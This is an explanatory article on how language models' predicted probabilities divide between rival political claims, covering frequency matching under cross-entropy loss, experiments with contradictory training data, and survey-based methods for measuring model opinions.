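# How Language Models Represent Contested Political Views in Their Predicted Probabilities

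## What a model's predicted probabilities are, and what they say about a political question

A large language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Developers train them on large collections of writing, mostly from the web, where people disagree about politics. When a sentence on a political subject could continue in two ways, a model therefore usually gives some probability to both. Those probabilities are evidence about how people write on the subject, but readers can easily mistake them for the model's opinion or for the odds that one side is right.

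### One unfinished sentence

Take the words "Raising the minimum wage would". Some people would carry on with "reduce poverty" and others with "reduce employment". A model trained on plenty of writing from both camps gives each continuation a share of the probability, because those five words leave open which camp the writer belongs to. With invented numbers, part of the picture might look like this:

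| Next word | Its probability | Word after that | Its probability, given the first | Both words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0.12 | workers | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| reduce | 0.10 | poverty | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| reduce | 0.10 | employment | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| hurt | 0.08 | businesses | 0.50 | 0.040 |

A model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. For simplicity, the table treats each word as one token. The context is all the text before the token being predicted. In a chat, that includes the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt", which users normally don't see), the conversation so far and any of its reply the model has already written. The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, or to whole continuations, given the context.

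Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, describe where the numbers come from. A neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If token *i* has the score *u_i*, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The exponential of a number is never zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Even an absurd claim about the minimum wage gets a little. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that a model can produce a given political claim, and have to look at how probable the claim is compared with competing claims.

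To find the probability of a longer stretch of text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{context}, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

In the table, "reduce poverty" has a probability of 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. Nearly every factor is below one, so even an ordinary paragraph has a very low probability. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called "log-probabilities" or "logprobs", which can be added instead of multiplied and stay at a manageable size.

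The word "reduce" also shows why the next token alone can be a poor guide to politics. Its probability of 0.10 can't be assigned to either side without the word that follows. A stance is the side a text or an answer takes on a policy question, whether for, against or neutral, and it usually becomes clear only over a whole continuation. The same stance can also be worded in many ways, and the table includes only a few of them. Its two favourable continuations add up to 0.078 and its two unfavourable ones to 0.060, so the favourable side has about 57% of their combined probability. But the four together account for less than 14% of the model's total probability, and including the continuations that the table leaves out could reverse the lean.

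Even sorting strings by outcome is harder than it looks. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which outcome of a coin toss the string "probably heads" should count towards. Political prose is harder to sort, because a string such as "Raising the minimum wage would hurt businesses" may be the start of a sentence that continues "at first, but it is still the right thing to do".

To produce text, a program has to pick tokens from the distribution. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A low temperature setting sharpens the distribution before the draw, and a high one flattens it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If no word outside the table is more probable than "help", greedy decoding begins every completion with "help", even though the model gave it a probability of only 12%. The method of picking can therefore turn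 a slight lean into the same answer every time.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is one that has been trained only to predict text, before developers train it to act as an assistant. Given "Should the minimum wage go up?", it may continue with an answer, another survey question, or the start of an argument in a comment section, because all of these follow such questions somewhere on the web.

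Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model to predict text, now using instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they take two candidate continuations of the same context, one labelled "accepted" and the other "rejected" (usually by a person), and train the model to produce the accepted kind.

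An assistant still works by next-token probabilities, but while a base model's probabilities approximate what somebody would write next, an assistant's approximate a good reply, as judged by the examples and preferences its developers chose. Wagner and Abend note that the example replies need not follow the distribution of the original training text, since developers compile them to include only helpful ones. A political lean in an assistant could therefore come from the web, post-training or both, and its answers alone aren't enough to determine which.

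### Three kinds of political question

How to interpret a split in a model's probabilities depends on what the question is about.

Some political disputes are about values. Two people could agree on every fact about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions and still disagree about whether the state should execute murderers. Others are about open empirical questions, such as whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. That question has an answer, at least for a given rise in a given place, but the evidence has not led economists to agree on it. Still others are about settled facts that one camp denies. Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but Journell writes in Kappan, a magazine for educators, that around 30% of Americans believed he was born in Kenya in 2016, at the end of his presidency.

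A contested question is a political question on which informed people disagree because their values differ, the evidence is unsettled, or both. Questions about the death penalty and the minimum wage are examples. Where Obama was born is not a contested question, no matter how many people dispute it, because the evidence settles it.

Real arguments often mix these kinds of question. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on what would happen to jobs and partly on how much a lost job should weigh against higher pay for those who keep theirs. Journell gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. When to end the shutdowns was an open question with several reasonable answers, but a student who argued for ending them by saying the virus was no deadlier than flu was relying on a claim that medical experts had already rejected.

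Much of the thinking about how to separate open questions from settled ones comes from education, because teachers have to decide which questions to present to a class as open. Journell thinks it would be ridiculous to make science teachers treat the Earth's shape as a controversy just because some people believe it is flat, so disagreement alone can't make a question open. For Robertson, an emerita professor at Syracuse University quoted on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, a question is open if the best answer is not yet known "to the satisfaction of the majority of informed persons" and each position has support that those people would acknowledge as a good reason.

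This is a version of what philosophers of education call the epistemic criterion, which makes a question's openness depend on evidence and reasons. Critics object that it is too demanding, because many political convictions rest on religion or personal experience rather than data. One rival test counts a question as open if it has traction in public life, for instance because it is on a ballot or before a legislature. Whether humans are causing climate change is settled under the epistemic criterion but open under the public-traction test for as long as politicians debate it. It is also settled if contested questions are defined by what informed people dispute, though what to do about the warming remains contested.

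Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) is still answering objections to a 2008 defence of the epistemic criterion. Some classifications are themselves politically charged. Journell argues that American teachers can treat same-sex marriage as settled since the Supreme Court ruled in its favour, while acknowledging that many Americans still oppose it.

Political questions can also become contested or settled over time. In Journell's account, which follows the education scholar Diana Hess, most Americans accepted the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, then came to argue about it, and by the late 1980s had largely settled on the view that it was wrong. A language model's training text can contain writing from every stage of such a shift, so some of the probability the model gives to a position may come from text written when that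 position was respectable.

AI developers make a similar distinction. In its guidance on political even-handedness, Anthropic wants its Claude models to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likewise separates purely factual questions from "should" questions and sets a different standard of neutrality for each.

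### Four meanings of "the model's view"

Someone who asks for a model's view of a claim could want any of four things. The claim that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment illustrates them, again with invented numbers.

A model's predicted probabilities can reflect how likely a claim is to be written. Suppose a base model is given the opening of a sentence, and the probability is split 55 to 45 between continuations that make the claim and those that deny it. This split depends on what people bother to write. Wagner and Abend mention the known tendency of language models to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Something similar probably happens in politics, since people who expect a policy to make little difference have less reason to write about it. People also write things they don't believe. Journell suspects that many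 of those who repeated the Kenya story did so for effect, knowing they had no evidence for it.

The phrase can also mean what the model answers by default. Suppose an assistant is asked the question a hundred times, with no instruction to take a side, and 95 of its replies amount to "yes, it would". Such consistent answers are compatible with the 55-to-45 split, because answering a question is a different task from continuing a text. Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with an example from grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that predicts text well should give "are" a probability close to how often writers use it there. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the best reply is "are" every time, provided it is the most common. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wants to call as many tosses correctly as possible should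 always call heads.

A model can also report other people's opinions. For example, when asked what share of American adults think that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, it might answer 40%. The percentages a model writes out in words or figures in such an answer are its verbalised distribution. A poll can show whether they are right, but they don't commit the model to any view on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment.

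The last quantity is the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a careful reading of all the evidence would support 70%. That number is a judgement about labour markets, and inspecting the model can't establish it. Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities would match the probabilities of events only if the training text consisted of faithful reports of those events, which it mostly doesn't. They recommend asking the model to state a probability outright. This gives the model's estimate, but they concede that such estimates are often poorly calibrated, meaning that claims given 70% don't turn out true about 70% of the time. Many researchers do read token probabilities as estimates about the world, but Wagner and Abend's objection looks hard to answer for politics, where so much writing sets out to persuade.

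The four figures for this claim (55%, 95%, 40% and 70%) each measure something different, so they could all differ even if a model is working as intended.

On settled factual questions, the share of people who believe a claim can differ greatly from the probability that it is true. Roughly a tenth of American adults believe that the Earth is flat, according to a 2022 survey that Wagner and Abend cite. A model would be correct to report this share but wrong to assign a 10% probability to the Earth being flat because of it.

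In a dispute about values, researchers can measure how much probability a base model gives to "The death penalty is wrong", record what an assistant replies when a user asks about it, and check the assistant's account of public opinion against polls. But the sentence can have a probability of being true only if moral claims can be true or false, which philosophers dispute.

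## Why training on opposed views gives each of them some probability

A base model divides its probability between rival political claims because developers train it to predict text by people who disagree, and near-certain predictions about such text score badly. This can be proved with a few lines of calculus, and the proof doesn't depend on which claims are true. Researchers have begun to test whether something else in training favours the correct side of a dispute, so far mostly with mathematics problems and invented biographies.

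### Matching the frequencies gives the lowest loss

During training, a program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model to make the token the writer used slightly more probable. These adjustments reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.61.

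Suppose that one context turns up many times in the training text. Continuation A follows it in a fraction *f* of cases, and continuation B follows it in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B the remaining 1 − *p*, its average loss in this context is

$$L(p) = -f \ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

The lowest point is where the derivative equals zero:

$$L'(p) = -\frac{f}{p} + \frac{1-f}{1-p} = 0$$

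Multiplying out gives *f*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *f*)*p*, and therefore *p* = *f*. The second derivative is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so there is no other minimum. If A follows 70% of the time, the numbers look like this:

| Probability given to A | Loss when A follows | Loss when B follows | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
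| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

A model that assigns 0.99 to A, the more common continuation, has an average loss more than twice that of a model that assigns it 0.70, and higher than that of an even split. The high loss comes from the 30% of cases in which B follows, each of which adds 4.61 nats. The loss grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

Training reaches the minimum in small steps, and a text has a larger effect when the model gave its continuation a low probability. With two options, let *p* be the model's probability for A. Each text in which A follows raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each text in which B follows lowers it in proportion to *p*. Suppose A follows in 70% of the texts and *p* has climbed to 0.9. The average increase from the A texts is then proportional to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the average decrease from the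 B texts is proportional to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability of A therefore falls until the two are equal, at 0.7.

The result holds for any number of continuations. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes the standard short proof. If continuation *i* follows the context with frequency *f_i* and the model gives it probability *p_i*, then by Gibbs' inequality

$$-\sum_i f_i \ln f_i \le -\sum_i f_i \ln p_i$$

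with equality only when every *p_i* equals *f_i*. The left side is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because writers differ. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training can only reduce this gap, since, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes, the rest of the loss is a constant. In the example, 0.61 nats are unavoidable, and putting 0.99 on A adds another 0.78.

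Frequency matching means giving each competing continuation a probability equal to the fraction of times it follows the same context in the training text. A model that does this at every token also does it for whole continuations, because a continuation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The *f* in the formula comes from counting pieces of text, so it can differ from the share of people who hold a view and from the probability that the view is true. The result also depends on the scoring rule. If training rewarded only the number of correct guesses, the best strategy would be to assign all the probability to A.

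Some evidence suggests that large base models behave roughly as the derivation predicts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning. It treats calibration as a natural result of the cross-entropy loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen even if a model doesn't reach the exact minimum of the loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. If that correction is easy to learn, the model should learn it during training.

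To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. Base models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the theory, because the correction is easy only if a model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. The theory allows any way of grouping answers, so in principle one could group them by political stance. But the questions in these tests had right answers, so the results don't directly show how a model divides probability between political camps.

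### Why real models only approximate the frequencies

The derivation makes two assumptions that fail for most text. It assumes that a context recurs often enough to have a meaningful frequency, and that a model can set its probabilities for that context without changing its probabilities for others.

Long passages rarely repeat word for word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of the sentence "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary", which is true of tens of thousands of people but had no exact match in a web search in December 2023. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a system for counting word sequences of any length, calls a context "sparse" if only one next token follows it in the training data. A model that only matched exact frequencies would give that token a probability of one. If a long paragraph about rent control appeared once on the web, the model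 would treat that writer's next word as the only possible one. The useful frequency is how often people would go on to say A or B if many of them had written the same opening. Nobody can look that number up, so a model has to estimate it from similar contexts.

Two claims that are equally common in the training text may not end up equally probable, because models generalise between contexts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and universities. Each set appeared in five texts, with a different style for each set. After training on these texts, Llama 2 gave facts from newspaper-style texts a higher probability than facts from social-media-style texts in 60.7% of comparisons, and a higher probability than facts from novel-style texts in 63.9%. It gave facts from correctly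 spelled texts a higher probability than facts from badly spelled ones in 59.5%. Newspaper and scientific-report styles were about even, at 50.3%.

The advantage of newspaper style over novels persisted when the test sentences were themselves in the style of a novel, so a simple match of style can't explain it. Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. They tested this with two groups of made-up newspapers, one of which agreed with other texts more often. The model came to favour new claims from that group, though nothing else distinguished the two. These scores measure how often the model finds one version more probable, not how much more probable. Still, they suggest that a political position found mainly in newspapers and journals could get somewhat more probability than its frequency alone would give it, and one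 found mainly in comment sections somewhat less.

A press release that appears on a thousand websites counts a thousand times in *f* unless developers remove the duplicates, although only one organisation wrote it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models reproduce a passage verbatim rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that they very rarely reproduce passages that occur only once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that more copies, a larger model and a longer prompt all increase memorisation.

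Removing duplicates helps a lot. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), over 1% of the tokens that a model wrote without a prompt were part of long passages copied from its training data, about ten times as much as for models trained on deduplicated text. But duplicates are still a problem. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers are running short of fresh text, which raises the risk of leftover copies. When repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, the damage depended heavily on how many times each one appeared. In the worst case for the largest model tested, the repetition wasted about a third of the computing power used for training.

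Small models may be unable to match the frequencies. A model computes its scores for the next token from an internal list of numbers, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if this list is too short for the complexity of the language, the model can't produce the right distribution in at least one context, however long it trains. Comparisons with people also suggest this. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) compared GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT with English speakers who chose words to continue a text, and found that the models reproduced the spread of people's answers rather poorly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that larger models matched people's answers better, and that training budget and deduplication also affected the match. These comparisons are only indirect evidence, because people who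 fill in a blank for a researcher may choose different words from people who write articles.

The length of a statement also affects its probability. A perfect frequency matcher would give two equally common statements the same probability even if one were three times as long. An imperfect model loses a little probability at each token, so a long statement loses more than a short one. Suppose two statements are equally common and the first token determines which one follows. If the model gives every later token a probability of 0.98 where a perfect matcher would give 1, a statement with ten more tokens keeps 82% of its probability and one with thirty more keeps 55%. The short statement then gets 60% of their combined probability instead of 50%.

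Long statements usually have more possible wordings, so each wording is rarer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" split probability between them even when they mean the same thing, so each gets less. A political position that people express in many ways can therefore seem to have little probability if a researcher checks only one wording.

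### Mathematics solved correctly and wrongly

If training only matched frequencies, a model would give a false claim as much probability as an equally common true one. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematics because a computer can check the answers and a researcher can control exactly how often each one appears.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In the "random" version of the data, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip and might end in 2*x* + 11. In the "coherent" version, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type followed the same false rule. One such rule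 might be that *a*(*b* + *c*) equals *ab* + *c*, which would give 2*x* + 5.

After training, Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share of the correct solution} = \frac{P(C)}{P(C) + P(W_1) + \dots + P(W_n)}$$

Here *C* is the correct solution, and *W*₁ to *Wₙ* are the possible wrong ones. For each problem, the training text contained one correct solution, one wrong solution and none of the other possible wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would therefore have a share of exactly 50%. This is the null value, the result to expect if correctness makes no difference.

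The more common test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This overstates any preference for the truth whenever errors can take several forms. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and spreads the other 0.50 evenly over ten errors, the correct answer is ten times as likely as each error, although half of the probability is on wrong answers. In the random data, problems had twelve possible errors on average. A model that hadn't memorized which error appeared in its training data would spread its probability over many of them.

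| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share for correct solution | Random errors: pairwise wins for correct solution | Coherent errors: share for correct solution | Coherent errors: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

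In the largest of these models, correct solutions had a 59.0% share against random errors, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. On the usual pairwise test, the advantage was 37 points. The share was 59.4% at the same model size on a second set of problems with a different error generator. Training therefore favoured correct answers over random errors, but by much less than the pairwise test suggests.

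The smaller models had very low shares partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never occurred, so the low shares don't mean that these models favoured errors. On a related set of problems, Krestnikov trained models without any false solutions, so the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

When the errors were coherent instead of random, the correct solutions' share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average. Among problems whose solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%, so a false rule applied consistently still received about half of the probability. Models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast on new problems, with shares of about 55–57% against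 random errors and 49–51% against coherent ones.

Training on ordinary prose didn't filter out consistent errors either. Krestnikov rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", then mixed the results with the originals in equal parts. Models trained on this mixture gave the original the higher probability in 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair because each original has only one false counterpart.

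When false solutions were more common than correct ones, the models favoured the false ones. When 60% of the texts used a coherent false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, this rose to 90% of pairs. Random errors had less effect. When each problem had four wrong solutions and one correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching.

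An earlier version of the paper argued that scattered errors lose probability because models favour the truth, which is easier to compress since a compact rule can reproduce all the correct answers. Krestnikov has withdrawn the two main pieces of evidence for this. In one of them, adding more false rules and picking one at random for each problem had raised the correct solution's pairwise score from 47% to 90%, but its share of the probability fell from 48% to 39%. The pairwise score rose because the errors were split among more rules.

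A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov kept the same list of possible errors and varied how the training text selected one of them. When the choice was random, the correct share was 54.9% in a model with 474 million parameters. When the choice depended on one visible digit in the problem, a pattern the model could learn, the share fell to 43.4%. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the error the pattern selected. The drop could reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false system, and the saved data aren't enough to tell which.

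One false rule was an exception to the finding about coherent rules. It added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The rule was consistent, and its solutions were as long as the correct ones, but the correct solutions still had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but a plausible one is that the rule conflicted with correct arithmetic elsewhere in the same texts.

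Another result would fit that explanation. The correct solution won 60% to 71% of pairs when problems included steps that checked a false rule's answers against a different area of mathematics, and about half of pairs without those checks. This test only compared pairs of solutions, though, and may exaggerate the effect.

### Two equally common answers in memory

The mathematics experiments compared a correct answer with a false one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) removed that difference by making up both answers. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For instance, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They then continued training four existing models on these texts and prompted each model to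 complete the contested fact, using five different phrasings.

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The averages were also nearly equal in Llama 3.2 (0.40 and 0.40), OPT (0.34 and 0.35) and Qwen3 (0.37 and 0.37). Versions of the models trained on only one biography per person gave that biography's answer probabilities between 0.60 and 0.66.

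The models probably divided their probability between the two answers for each person, rather than settling on the first answer for half of the people and the second for the other half. Both patterns would produce similar averages, but other measurements make the latter unlikely. In GPT-2 XL, the first answer was among the two most probable in 89% of tests and the second in 87%, so both must have been in the top two in most tests. In the other models, each answer was in the top two in 74–82% of tests.

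The phrasing of the prompt often decided which answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, each answer ranked first under at least one of the five phrasings for 49% of the people, and in the other models this happened for 65–69%. A conflict in the training text can therefore leave both answers easy to elicit, even when a single prompt clearly favors one.

The experiment repeated the invented biographies 20 or 40 times in a short period of extra training, and Pham and colleagues caution that conflicts created this way may differ from those that arise naturally during the original training. In ordinary text, rival claims come with different sources, styles and arguments, and one may be far more common than the other.

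Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for the effects of natural disagreement in *DYNAMICQA*. They searched the edit histories of articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics for cases in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back. After filtering out likely vandalism and synonyms, they turned the remaining cases into 694 questions, each with two disputed answers. They expected models to spread probability over several competing answers to these questions, and to answer questions about unchanging facts more consistently.

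They measured semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping sampled answers by meaning and is higher when the probability is spread over more groups. Disputed questions had a higher average than unchanging facts in Llama 2 (19.0 against 17.7) and Mistral (12.4 against 11.5), but the two averages were almost identical in Qwen2.

Several things make the comparison less reliable. All three models had been through post-training, which can change how varied a model's answers are. A model may also give many different answers because it lacks information about the subject, and Marjanović and colleagues concluded that semantic entropy reflects more than conflicts in the training text. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which questions were valid. *DYNAMICQA* is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect, though it used real disputes, which the newer experiments mostly lack.

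### What carries over to politics

None of these experiments trained models on rival ideologies, so applying their results to politics is an inference based on a similarity between ideologies and coherent false rules. Someone halfway through a libertarian or socialist essay on rent control can usually guess the writer's position on the minimum wage, because in each ideology a few shared premises connect many positions. A model that can infer the writer's camp from the context should therefore be able to predict either kind of text fairly well.

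In Krestnikov's experiments, false answers lost probability mainly when the model couldn't predict which one would come next. Most rival ideologies give predictable answers, so the cross-entropy loss alone may do little to lower the probability of either, even if one relies on factual mistakes. In disputes about values, there may be no correct answer for training to favour.

Minority positions should also keep some probability. Suppose 5% of the texts that follow some context take a minority position. A model that gives this position a probability of 5% has an average loss of 0.20 nats, while one that gives it 0.1% has a loss of 0.35. Given enough data and a large enough model, training should keep the probability at around 5%.

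A view may seem less common than it is when its supporters are split between several versions of it. Imagine that half of all writers on some tax want to keep its current rate, while the other half want to change it but are split evenly between ten proposals. A model that matches these frequencies gives each half 50%, but it gives the current rate ten times the probability of any one proposal. A program that always picks the most probable answer would therefore always choose the current rate. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, when models with 86 million parameters always wrote the most probable next token, those trained on scattered errors solved 53% of the problems and those trained on coherent errors solved only 36%.

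The comparison between ideologies and false rules has limits. A false rule in algebra can be almost self-contained, but political movements make claims about wages, crime and the climate, which statistics, news reports and textbooks also cover. The exception among Krestnikov's coherent rules and the problems with built-in checks suggest that a consistent falsehood may lose probability if it repeatedly conflicts with other text. Models therefore seem most likely to treat opposed views nearly equally on value judgements and on claims that little other text bears on, and less likely to do so on factual claims that conflict with a large body of independent writing. Today's leading models are also far larger than those in these experiments and may be better at connecting a claim with distant evidence against it.

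Even so, any such correction would favour whatever agrees with most of the training text. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model came to favour made-up newspapers because other texts, all of them fiction, backed them up. If most writers on a subject share a mistake, the same tendency would strengthen it.

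## How researchers read political opinions from a model's probabilities

Researchers cannot add up the probabilities of every sentence in which a model might support or oppose a higher minimum wage, so they estimate its leanings from a small part of its behaviour. They usually read the probabilities it assigns to the options in a survey question, ask the question many times and count the answers, ask the model to write down percentages, or have it write longer texts and judge which side each one takes. These methods often give different results, partly because they measure different things and partly because small changes to a question can change the answer.

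### Three ways to put a survey question to a model

Suppose a survey asks whether the minimum wage should go up, and the options are A (definitely), B (probably), C (probably not) and D (definitely not). The quickest method is to give the model the question and the options, end the prompt with "Answer:", and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. Other tokens always get some probability, so researchers rescale the four figures to sum to one. If the letters have probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 (invented numbers), they total 0.50, and the rescaled figures, called the log-probability distribution, are 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04.

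The method takes one run of the model and requires no random sampling. But the rescaled figures no longer show that half of the probability went to tokens that weren't answers. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) also note in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, citing earlier research, that the most likely letter can differ from what the model would say in a longer response. Outsiders can use the method only if the developer lets them see token probabilities.

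Repeated sampling avoids that last problem. Researchers ask the same question many times, often at a temperature of 1, and count the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, drew 20 responses to each prompt. If every reply is a single letter, sampling only approximates the log-probability distribution and takes more computation, but it also works for replies of a paragraph or more. Sampling can miss rare answers. A position with a probability of 2% has about a 67% chance of never appearing in 20 replies.

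The other option is to have the model write out the percentages, for instance 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D. This verbalised distribution requires neither token probabilities nor repeated questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used it to compare models with people in 66 countries and regions, because it had matched human answers better than the alternatives in earlier tests. However, the percentages a model writes may not match the answers it gives.

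### Scoring a model against a population

To compare a model's distribution with a survey, many researchers use an alignment score:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}}{N-1}$$

*N* is the number of options, which must have a natural order. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of "moving" that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all of the probability by one option costs 1. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers average it over questions. To calculate the distance, one adds up each distribution from the first option onwards and sums the gaps between the running totals:

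$$\mathrm{WD} = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{people}}(k) \right|$$

Here *F*(*k*) is the share of answers that fall on the first *k* options. Imagine that people split 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on the minimum wage question:

| | A | B | C | D | Running totals after A, B and C | WD | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | | |
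| Model that always picks B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Flat guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The model that always picks B scores 0.63, although B is one of the two least popular answers. The flat guess scores 0.97, and a program could produce it without reading the question. The guess does well only because these people are almost evenly divided. If they had split 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, it would have scored 0.53.

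A high score can therefore mean that a model predicts a population's answers well, or that the population is divided and the model spreads its probability fairly evenly across the answers. Comparing the model's score with the score for giving every answer equal probability helps distinguish the two cases.

### When the stated percentages and the likeliest answer disagree

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) directly compared stated percentages with option probabilities. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and ethics. They told three models to respond as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions, once with a single letter and once with percentages.

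| Model | Alignment score, option probabilities | Alignment score, stated percentages | Questions with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 60.5% |

The stated percentages came closer to the survey results in all three models. But on an average of 37% of questions across the models, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose. Using the stated percentages to predict the model's answers under greedy decoding would give the wrong answer on those questions.

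The stated percentages weren't clearly better at matching a country's most popular answer, either. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, they scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for the option probabilities. The stated percentages did better because their spread across the options was closer to that of human answers. Liu and colleagues measured this spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has the entire share and 1 when all options have equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt named no country, the stated percentages averaged between 0.83 and 0.87, which is slightly too even, while the option probabilities averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, which is far too concentrated.

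Some of this concentration may be a reasonable response to the request. If a prompt asks for one answer from a typical person, the best reply is the most popular answer every time. But that can't explain the 37%, because a model following this strategy would choose the option it had given the highest percentage.

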